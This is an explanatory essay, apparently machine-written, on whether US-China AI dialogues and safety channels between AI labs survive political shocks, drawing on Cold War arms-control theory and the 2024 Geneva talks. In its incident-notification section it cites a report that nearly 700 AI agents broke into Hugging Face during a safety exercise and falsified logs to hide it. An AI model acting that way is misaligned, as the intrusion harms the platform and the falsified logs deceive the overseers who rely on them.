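# Do US-China AI talks and safety channels between AI labs survive political crises?

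## What these channels are and what counts as surviving a crisis

The United States and China compete hard over artificial intelligence, as do the companies that build the most capable AI models, but these rivals also talk to each other about safety. US and Chinese officials meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the two governments have agreed to set up a line for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have tested one another's models for dangerous behaviour, and they share some warnings about threats. Both kinds of arrangement require people to tell a rival things that could embarrass them or help the rival catch up. People do this more readily in calm years than after a spying scandal or a military clash, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

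A channel is a standing arrangement, such as a phone line, a regular meeting or a data-sharing agreement, through which two parties exchange warnings, information or test results. A shock is an event outside the channel's routine business that makes continuing it politically difficult, such as a military clash, new sanctions or a serious accident. A shock can also be the kind of event a channel exists to handle. If an AI system from one country shut down a hospital in the other, officials would have reason to use a warning line, but public anger could stop them from using it.

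### What exists in December 2026

Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI and the beginnings of a warning line. Officials held a first session in September 2026, and later that month President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and add a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two sides then confirmed 27 November for the next session, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The warning line is less developed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, said in November that the governments were still building it, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert,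 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The same year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A single round of tests is closer to an event than a channel, but it becomes a channel if the companies repeat it or at least commit to doing so.

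### Who talks, and what they exchange

Diplomats classify talks by whether the participants can commit their governments. Official dialogue, or track one, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or track two, brings together academics, retired officials and other experts who have no such authority. This lets them suggest ideas that a serving official could not, but it also means nobody has to act on what they agree.

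Many meetings fall between official and unofficial. In August 2026 a "track 1.5" dialogue met in Beijing for the third time, with participants from Chinese agencies and think tanks and, on the American side, groups including the Asia Society, a New York policy organisation. AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The distinction matters in a crisis because a government can cancel an official meeting as an obvious punishment, whereas experts can often keep meeting without any minister having to defend it. Unofficial channels are therefore more likely to survive, but their survival is weaker evidence of what the governments themselves would tolerate.

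Incident notification means telling another party that an accident or dangerous event has occurred or may affect it. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, what the US and China would need to do before they could notify each other. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

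The threshold for using the line is hard to set. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps without supervision, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA cited a Reuters account of such a case, in which nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital shutdown. Triolo's trigger might lead to frequent calls about events that hurt nobody, while Chan's might leave the line unused for years, so nobody would know whether it worked.

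Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Notification is less useful for attacks, since a government has good reason to report an accident or unexpected behaviour but very little reason to report its own attack.

In joint evaluation, one AI developer gives another access to its model for safety testing. The tester runs its own experiments, such as checking whether the model will help with a dangerous request, and shares the results, which may include problems the owner's staff missed. This takes more trust than a warning does, because the tester learns where a competitor's product fails. Governments can take the milder step of comparing testing methods without giving a rival access to the models. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practice in evaluating and testing new models before release, according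 to Report's account of his speech.

### Existence, use and value

Saying that a channel survived a crisis could mean that nobody has withdrawn from it, that people still use it, or that what they exchange is still worth having. One of these can be true without the others often enough that each is worth checking. Persistence means that people keep using the channel through a shock, not just that it still formally exists.

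Formal existence is the easiest form of survival to maintain. Two presidents can create a channel in an afternoon, and their successors can leave it formally in place for decades. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless the agencies behind it can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

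The records of a channel's use are mainly dates and attendance lists, and even these can conflict. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the first meeting of their working group, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. One count probably starts from the leaders' agreement in September and the other from the group's founding, but the two accounts give different impressions of how established the group is. Warning lines are meant to be used rarely, so the fair measure of their use is whether somebody answers when the other side calls.

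The phrase "the talks continued" can mislead most about the talks' value. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue largely as another support for the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised exercise in managing risk. A government that wants a meeting mainly as a sign of good relations achieves its aim when the meeting takes place,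 regardless of what is said there.

Public statements seldom show whether talks had substance. Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese navy called three days of talks in November 2026 "candid, practical and constructive". The navy could have said the same whether the two sides frankly compared near-collisions or only read prepared speeches.

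Political scientists call such arrangements confidence-building measures. These are steps, usually exchanges of information or rules of conduct, that rivals take to avoid misreading each other, without limiting their forces. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) includes among the risks of such measures that negotiating them can become an end in itself and crowd out the practical benefits.

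*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. On that view, even a dull meeting does some good, because the officials who attended know whom to call later. This is plausible, but only a crisis can test it. Until then, a dull meeting counts as use of the channel, but its value is unknown.

Talks can produce agreements that do not appear in any published document. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in China in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This may have been the meeting's most important result on AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). An unwritten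 understanding is also easier to forget or deny.

### Five outcomes

A channel that meets a shock can come out of it in one of five conditions.

1. Uninterrupted: both parties go on using it. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it to communicate with the Soviet Union during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks recounts.
2. Suspended and restored: one party announces a halt that either side can reverse, and the channel later resumes. The length of the gap matters here as much as the return. China halted talks with the American military on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. For some 20 months, then, the two navies had to manage without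 them.
3. Lapsed: the channel ends by disuse, and nobody announces anything. The Geneva talks of May 2024 had no second round. When officials prepared to meet in September 2026, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the meeting as the first official one devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office.
4. Ended: a party declares that it is stopping. European and North American states exchange information about their armed forces under an agreement called the Vienna Document. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing such information.
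5. Alive on paper but unanswered: nobody has withdrawn, but one side does not respond, or responds so rarely that the other cannot count on it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, and the two countries agreed in November 2023 to unfreeze it. Actual contacts through it were limited, according to UA.News. This is a mild case, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether calls went unanswered or whether hardly anyone placed them.

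These are not always easy to tell apart. A suspension that nobody lifts becomes an end, and for the first year or two a suspension and an end look the same. The US-China AI talks raise a different problem: whether a channel that returns in another form has resumed or been replaced. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the 2026 talks a "restart", but also notes that diplomats and science officials handled the first round, whereas trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating. China's commerce ministry called the September 2026 session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

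The 2026 dialogue seems to be a new channel rather than the old one restored after a gap of about 28 months, which would mean the old one lapsed. Different officials now run the talks through different arrangements, and nobody in 2024 had announced a pause that could later be lifted. Calling it a restoration would also make lapses almost impossible to find, since rivals who stop talking about a subject usually take it up again eventually.

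### Why the channels still open are a biased sample

Studying only the channels that exist today can make such channels seem more durable than they are, because it leaves out the ones that failed. Suppose rivals open ten channels, a shock hits all of them, and six lapse. Someone who later examines the four still open will find that all of them withstood a shock, even though the true survival rate is four in ten. Lapses distort the picture more than declared endings do, because a lapse leaves no announcement to find later.

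Counting new channels that have not yet faced a crisis would also distort the assessment. The governments have not finished building the 2026 AI incident line. Until it has been through a crisis, it should not count as evidence for or against the durability of such lines.

The channels that rivals agree to open are also a selective sample. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. If governments mostly agree to channels they expect to be able to maintain, the channels that survive will tend to be modest. Their record would then be a poor guide to whether a more demanding arrangement would survive, such as an agreement to let the other side test unreleased models.

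Secrecy biases the public record in the opposite direction. A government that suspends talks as punishment wants that known publicly, but a warning that arrived in time may stay classified for decades, and a crisis it prevented will not appear on any list of crises. The record therefore probably misses quiet successes as well as quiet lapses, and there is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

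A fairer way to count is to start with the channels that rivals opened, follow each one to its first serious shock, and record how long any interruption lasted. This would include the 2024 Geneva dialogue, which a survey of the channels open today would miss.

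## Why a channel between rivals might last, and why it might not

Most of the theory about cooperation between rivals comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither trusted the other's promises. Some scholars explained why two such governments would keep a channel open through a crisis, while others gave reasons to expect them to close it. The two groups of scholars disagree most sharply about channels that both governments value.

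### Cooperation without trust

In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling argued, in an essay reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), that the two superpowers shared an interest in avoiding a war neither wanted. He reasoned that if each side believes attacking first brings an advantage, each has a reason to attack as soon as war looks likely, even if it would much prefer peace. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a phrase Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. A false alarm is then very dangerous, so both sides gain from a way to check whether an alarm is real.

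This common interest, Schelling wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought that pretending to trust each other would get in the way, because two governments that admit their distrust can see more clearly what they have in common. Ancient despots who hated one another still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Such a bargain holds because each side expects that if it breaks the bargain, the other will too.

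Schelling's main example was a pause in nuclear testing, which Washington and Moscow were then observing without a written agreement. He expected a complete pause to last longer than a selective one, because a limit full of fine distinctions invites behaviour that the other side cannot interpret. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed within weeks. The bargain ended much as his account would suggest, with one side abandoning the pause because the other had. But we cannot tell from his account how large a shock it takes to make the first side abandon it.

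Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Jervis points out, they placed the rivals' common interest in military policy, where most people thought the conflict was deepest. This is a stronger claim than that enemies can usually find something to agree on. It follows that a channel for preventing accidents should be most valuable when relations are worst, and that both sides should keep it open through a crisis.

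Governments began with small measures. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped bring about the Washington-Moscow hotline, and a naval agreement on avoiding incidents at sea followed in 1972. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together 35 states from both blocs and neutral countries, then turned to armies. Under its *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), governments would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The commitment was voluntary, and each host decided how many foreign observers to invite. Because its territory extends beyond Europe, the Soviet Union was expected to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European states.

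The next agreement, CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice to 42 days. It also let any state demand an inspection on another's territory if it doubted the other's compliance. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could not delay them by disputing the reasons for the request, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. According to Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

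The inspection rule matters in a crisis. Under the Helsinki terms, a government could withhold an invitation just when its neighbours were most worried. The Stockholm terms ruled this out on paper, but they were only "politically binding". A state that refused an inspection would have embarrassed itself and alarmed the others, but it would not have broken a treaty.

The Stockholm talks went ahead even though other arms control efforts were failing. Two sets of negotiations on nuclear missiles had collapsed in late 1983, which left Stockholm as the only East-West arms control forum, according to *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998). Fisher gives much of the credit to West European leaders, who wanted to save something of the earlier thaw and faced large peace movements at home. The talks also benefited from being relatively unimportant. The American public was watching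 the missile negotiations, so the diplomats in Stockholm may have had more room to compromise.

The Stockholm conference is reasonable evidence that rivals can do useful work when relations are bad, if their talks get little attention. It is weaker evidence that an established channel survives a shock, because the conference opened in January 1984, after the missile talks had broken down.

### The objection that these measures work when nobody needs them

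*The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE* (Zagorski, 2024) uses as an epigraph the political scientist Timothy Crawford's claim that arms control is "most readily achieved and likely to work when it is least needed". If Crawford is right, we may learn very little from an agreement's good record, because governments sign agreements when they are already on tolerable terms, relations stay tolerable, and the agreements get credit for a calm they did not produce.

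The end of the Cold War fits this objection fairly well. Jervis observed that enormous obstacles to arms control vanished once Mikhail Gorbachev began to liberalise the Soviet Union. He concluded that change inside the country had done more for arms control than clever negotiating ideas. Fisher writes that nobody had clearly established whether confidence-building measures changed East-West relations, helped along a change already under way, or made no difference.

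Defenders reply that restraint and good relations can each encourage the other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* accepts that good relations make agreements easier but argues that restraint can also improve relations, which makes further restraint possible. That seems right, but it does not help much with a sudden shock, when relations may collapse faster than restraint can repair them.

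In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Page Fortna statistically tested a version of the objection that agreements merely reflect good relations. She measured how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states since 1946, allowing for factors such as how decisive the victory was and how deadly the war had been. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, including those that created demilitarised zones or joint commissions to settle disputes. This counts against the objection. However, her measure of failure was a return to war, so a hotline that went unanswered for years would still count as a success if the two sides didn't fight.

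Some critics go further and say hostile governments will break any agreement once it becomes inconvenient. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes this argument about authoritarian states, citing the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that China and Russia do not want "stability" as Washington defines it, because it would preserve an international order they are trying to change.

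These criticisms concern limits on weapons, which a state can gain a great deal by secretly exceeding. A warning line sets no such limits, so there is less to gain from cheating. A government can still lie on the line or fail to answer it, and has a motive to do so if it benefits from its rival's uncertainty. China has made a related argument that safety channels encourage the other side to take risks.

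Fisher reports a complaint by the scholar Marie-France Desjardins that governments and analysts had begun to call almost any friendly contact a confidence-building measure, and that the aim of these measures had drifted from military security towards cooperation for its own sake. The aim affects whether a channel survives, because a crisis removes the reason for a meeting held to show goodwill but makes a line kept open to prevent accidents more useful.

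People working on AI have borrowed these tools directly. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to propose ways of reducing AI's risks to international security. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes crisis hotlines and incident sharing, among other measures. Washington and Beijing had not yet held their first official talks on AI, so there was no record of such a channel under strain, and the argument had to rest largely on analogy with the Cold War.

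The analogy is weakest for inspections, which were the main advance made at Stockholm. An officer who visits a military exercise can count tanks, and the host cannot easily hide a division. Software is much easier to copy and conceal, and a visitor to a data centre would learn little about what the models running there can do. A government that receives a warning about an AI system will therefore often have to take the sender's word for what happened, and will be least willing to do that when relations are bad.

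### Narrow tasks and the specialists who do them

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, proposed that governments hand practical tasks, such as running transport links, to specialised international bodies, each designed around its task. People would come to rely on the services and would not want a political quarrel to interrupt them. Mitrany was impatient with grand schemes for world order, and complained in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem (Mitrany, 1948).

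Mitrany's approach, known as functionalism, suggests that functional exchanges, in which specialists from rival countries work together on a narrow practical task, should outlast broad political dialogues. Engineers comparing methods for testing AI models have less to quarrel about than ministers discussing the future of the technology. The weakness of this approach is that ministers can order the engineers to stop. A French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, criticizes Mitrany for trusting too much in common needs, and for an approach that ends up suggesting that experts can resolve political conflicts through debate.

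Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, tried to repair the theory in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization. He argued that no task is purely technical, because someone always has to decide who pays and who benefits. He thought cooperation lasts and spreads when organised groups such as companies, unions or ministries find that it serves their interests and press for more of it.

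If Haas's version is right, a channel's survival depends on who at home would complain if it closed. Airlines would protest if two countries stopped sharing air traffic data, but almost nobody would defend a line known to a few dozen officials. This is in tension with the Stockholm experience, where low visibility seemed to help. An obscure channel attracts few opponents, but it also has little support if a leader decides to close it.

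Ernst Haas's son Peter, also a political scientist, shifted attention to the specialists themselves. In his introduction to a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he described "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem and standards of evidence, and who want governments to act on what they know. Governments rely on these networks most when they are unsure what to do, as they often are after a shock. A serious AI accident could therefore strengthen contact between specialists in rival countries, because leaders would want someone to explain what had gone wrong.

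In the same issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He traced how American strategists, including Schelling, developed their theory around 1960 and brought it into the US government, and how it then reached Soviet officials, partly through meetings between scientists. He saw the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles as the result. The process took more than a decade, so specialists who have only recently met are unlikely to have this kind of influence in their first crisis.

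It also depended on some of the same people staying involved. If Peter Haas is right, handing the US-China AI talks to trade negotiators probably undid much of whatever shared understanding the 2024 delegations had begun to build. Expert contact is also vulnerable to spying scandals, when knowing one's foreign counterparts well can become a reason for suspicion.

### Why a valued channel can be the first to go

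Linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another. Richard Nixon's administration practised it openly from 1969, when it told Soviet leaders that progress on arms talks would depend partly on their conduct over Vietnam and the Middle East. A threat to stop something has force only if the other side wants it to continue, so a government that wants to punish a rival will choose to suspend a channel that the rival values.

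Suspending talks also does little harm in the short run and makes the news the same day, whereas sanctions hurt exporters and military moves can get people killed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering a treaty that limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and the Senate never approved it.

Countries at war can cooperate, but that cooperation can also break down. *Costly Signals*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses the deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea as an example of enemies cooperating because it suited them both. Russia left the deal in July 2023, complaining that obstacles to its own food and fertiliser exports remained. Leaving probably seemed a useful way to apply pressure partly because the deal was valuable to Ukraine and to grain importers.

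Linking issues can also keep a channel open, because a government that walks away from a package loses the parts it likes. The Helsinki negotiators sorted their subjects into "baskets" for security, economic ties and humanitarian matters, and Fisher notes that this let them trade a concession in one for a gain in another. Schelling had given a reason to expect this. A single small measure usually favours one side, but the biases tend to cancel out as more measures are added to the package.

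A bundled channel is also exposed to unrelated disputes. An AI dialogue that is part of trade negotiations may survive a dispute about AI because both governments want the trade deal, but then end over a dispute about tariffs. Bundling probably helps a channel when the rest of the relationship is more stable than the channel itself, and harms it otherwise.

Leaders also worry about how continuing to talk will look. Jervis sees a tension between Schelling's work on arms control, where he recommends reassurance to prevent accidental war, and his work on deterrence, where he recommends showing resolve to avoid appearing weak. A leader in a crisis faces both dangers at once, and answering the rival's call may reduce the risk of accidental war but make the leader look weaker.

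### A repeated game, with numbers

Game theorists model the choice between cooperating and quitting as a game that the same players expect to play many times. The standard version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod described a contest in which experts submitted computer programs to play the game repeatedly. The winner, tit for tat, was one of the simplest entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

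Axelrod also worked out when such cooperation is stable. In his tournament, a player scored 5 points for betraying a cooperator, 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both betrayed and 0 for cooperating with a player who betrayed. With those scores, a player facing tit for tat gains nothing by betraying it if the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If players care less than that about the future, or think the game may soon end, the immediate gain from betrayal can outweigh the later losses.

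The same reasoning gives a simple test of whether a government will keep a channel open, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a channel gives a side a benefit *b* in each period, and the side values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before it. Suspending the channel closes it for *k* periods. Continuing through the crisis brings a one-off loss *c*, made up of political blame for talking to the rival and the leverage the side gives up by not suspending.

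A suspension loses the side *b* in the first period, *bd* in the second, *bd*² in the third, and so on for *k* periods. These losses add up to *b*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*), so the side continues if

*b*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) > *c*.

Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 5. Three channels then come out as follows.

| Weight on the next period (*d*) | Periods closed (*k*) | Benefit lost by suspending | Decision when *c* = 5 |
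|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 6.5 | continue |
| 0.7 | 10 | about 3.2 | suspend |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | suspend |

The middle row shows a government that cares less about the future, perhaps because its leaders face an election or expect the relationship to collapse anyway. No threat of a longer closure would change its mind, because it would lose only about 3.3 even from a permanent one.

The government in the last row is just as patient as the one in the top row, but it suspends the channel because it expects it to be running again after two periods. It loses less from a short suspension than from a long one. With these numbers, the patient government continues only if a suspension would last at least seven periods.

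Diplomats naturally want a channel that can restart quickly, with staff on standby and an agreed procedure for resuming, because that shortens any gap. But when a channel is easy to restart, a side gives up less by suspending it as a punishment, so there may be more gaps. A channel that takes years to rebuild should be suspended less often, but each suspension will leave the two sides without contact for much longer.

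The model's most serious simplification is that the benefit stays the same in every period. The benefit of a regular meeting may be roughly constant, but a warning line may be worth most during a crisis. Jervis recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. A quick and believable explanation from Moscow would have been worth more that day than in several years of calm. If the benefit in the first period rises from 1 to 5, the government would lose 5.9 instead of 1.9 from the two-period suspension in the last row, so it continues.

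The model also treats the downside of continuing as fixed, but part of it depends on the rival. The more the rival values the channel, the more leverage a government gives up by leaving it open. If a channel becomes more useful to both sides, each government has more to lose by suspending it, but also more leverage to gain. Linkage therefore means that a more useful channel will not necessarily last longer.

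A channel between rival governments stops if either one prefers to stop, and each weighs its own benefits and drawbacks with its own degree of patience. A government that suspends the channel cannot decide alone how long it stays closed, because its rival may refuse to return when invited. Within a government, the leader who takes the blame for continuing is seldom the official who benefits from the information.

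### Predictions for the cases

Each explanation implies something that the history of real channels could contradict.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building | Rivals keep accident-prevention channels open even when relations are at their worst | A government closes an accident line during the kind of crisis it was built for |
| The "least needed" objection | Channels work in good years and stop in bad ones | Rivals use a channel heavily during a serious clash |
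| Functionalism (Mitrany) | Narrow technical exchanges outlast broad political talks | Technical work stops first while political talks go on |
| Functionalism as Ernst Haas revised it | Channels last when organised groups at home would lose by their closure | A channel with no domestic backers survives a major shock |
| Expert communities | Channels last while the same specialists stay in place and leaders listen to them | A channel fails although its specialists keep their posts and their access |
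| Linkage | Governments first cut the channel that the rival values most | A government cuts minor contacts and spares the valued one |
| Repeated game | Governments suspend channels more readily if they are easy to restore | Easily restored channels meet similar shocks and are suspended no more often than others |

Many cases will fit several rows. If a small technical exchange survives a war scare, Mitrany's followers can say its narrowness saved it, while a believer in linkage can say nobody valued it enough to bother cutting it. The most useful cases are those where one shock hits several channels between the same two governments, because the order in which the channels close shows what each government was willing to give up. A technical channel that both sides value highly is also a good test, since functionalism predicts it will be among the last to close and linkage among the first.

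## The first US-China AI dialogue, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They also restored contacts between their militaries and reached a deal on fentanyl. The AI agreement was vaguer, and neither government made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the White House promised in its summary to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks", while the Chinese summary only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation.

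Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting a line to Washington for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper he believed they were convinced in principle. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a slow process.

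### The Geneva meeting

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

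American officials told reporters before the meeting that they wanted to discuss risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and were not seeking "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China takes part in international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. Both governments could therefore get some of what they wanted from a single meeting.

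Four people who attended told The Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

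He also thought their lack of interest was sincere, because China was concentrating on applying AI across its economy and found talk of losing control of advanced systems rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and argues that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation understood the risks better than it admitted, and its indifference was partly a bargaining position.

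Each government published its own summary the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and had affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, was similarly polite, but it recorded a stern protest against American "restrictions and pressure". China also called for the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI and said both sides would carry out what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Neither summary gave a date for another meeting.

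### A second round, agreed but never scheduled

The two governments did cooperate on AI at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, a friendly gesture that was easy to make because neither text was binding. The American-led resolution was adopted before the Geneva meeting, so the meeting cannot have led to it.

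Sullivan flew to Beijing in late August for talks with Wang. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then announced, in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), that the two sides had agreed on a video call between regional military commanders and on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". Sullivan told reporters they had discussed "work towards another round", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Both governments accepted a second round in principle, and neither is known to have refused one later, but they never set a date.

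The Chinese ministry had announced the commanders' call in the same sentence as the AI talks, and the call took place in September, so the two governments were able to carry out at least one of the announced items quickly. AI may have mattered less to them. When a Chinese journalist asked Sullivan what Washington hoped to achieve with China before January, he mentioned counter-narcotics and military contacts but not AI.

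### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary included a similar statement, Reuters reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

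The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both militaries free to use AI in earlier steps, such as detecting a missile launch or advising a commander. That is narrower than the Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The sentence also did not require either side to meet again or to show the other anything.

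Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that even this took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart visibly from Moscow's position to agree. China itself had not joined a declaration with similar wording at a conference in Seoul that autumn, as a reporter reminded Sullivan in Lima.

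*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter on AI safety in China, probably gives the Geneva dialogue too much credit when it says the dialogue produced the Lima statement. If the statement took more than a year to negotiate, negotiations began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, at least six months before the delegations met in Geneva. The meeting may have helped, but the statement is better evidence of what the presidents and their closest advisers could do than of what the AI dialogue could.

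### The arms control talks that Beijing did suspend

American and Chinese officials had also met in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024) reported that by May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive answer to American proposals for reducing the risk of conflict. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussions about a new round of talks, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

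Six weeks later the same ministry announced an agreement to hold a second round of AI talks. The announcement also included Wang's demand that the United States "stop arming Taiwan". So Beijing agreed to talk about AI despite the arms sales it had just cited as its reason for not talking about nuclear weapons.

Washington wanted both sets of talks, so Beijing probably treated them differently because of what it expected to gain. American officials say China was rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal, which gave it little reason to discuss limits, while the AI talks offered some of the insight and standing that Zhao described. China therefore lost little by suspending the arms control talks. It had already been avoiding another meeting for months, so the announcement changed little in practice, except that Beijing could now blame Washington for the lack of talks.

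This is linkage, but Beijing lost little by using a channel that Washington valued and Beijing itself did not much want. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether China would give up talks that it valued too.

### The gap of 2025

In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He later told The Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". The State Department post that Center had held also ceased to exist with the transition, according to Asia Society.

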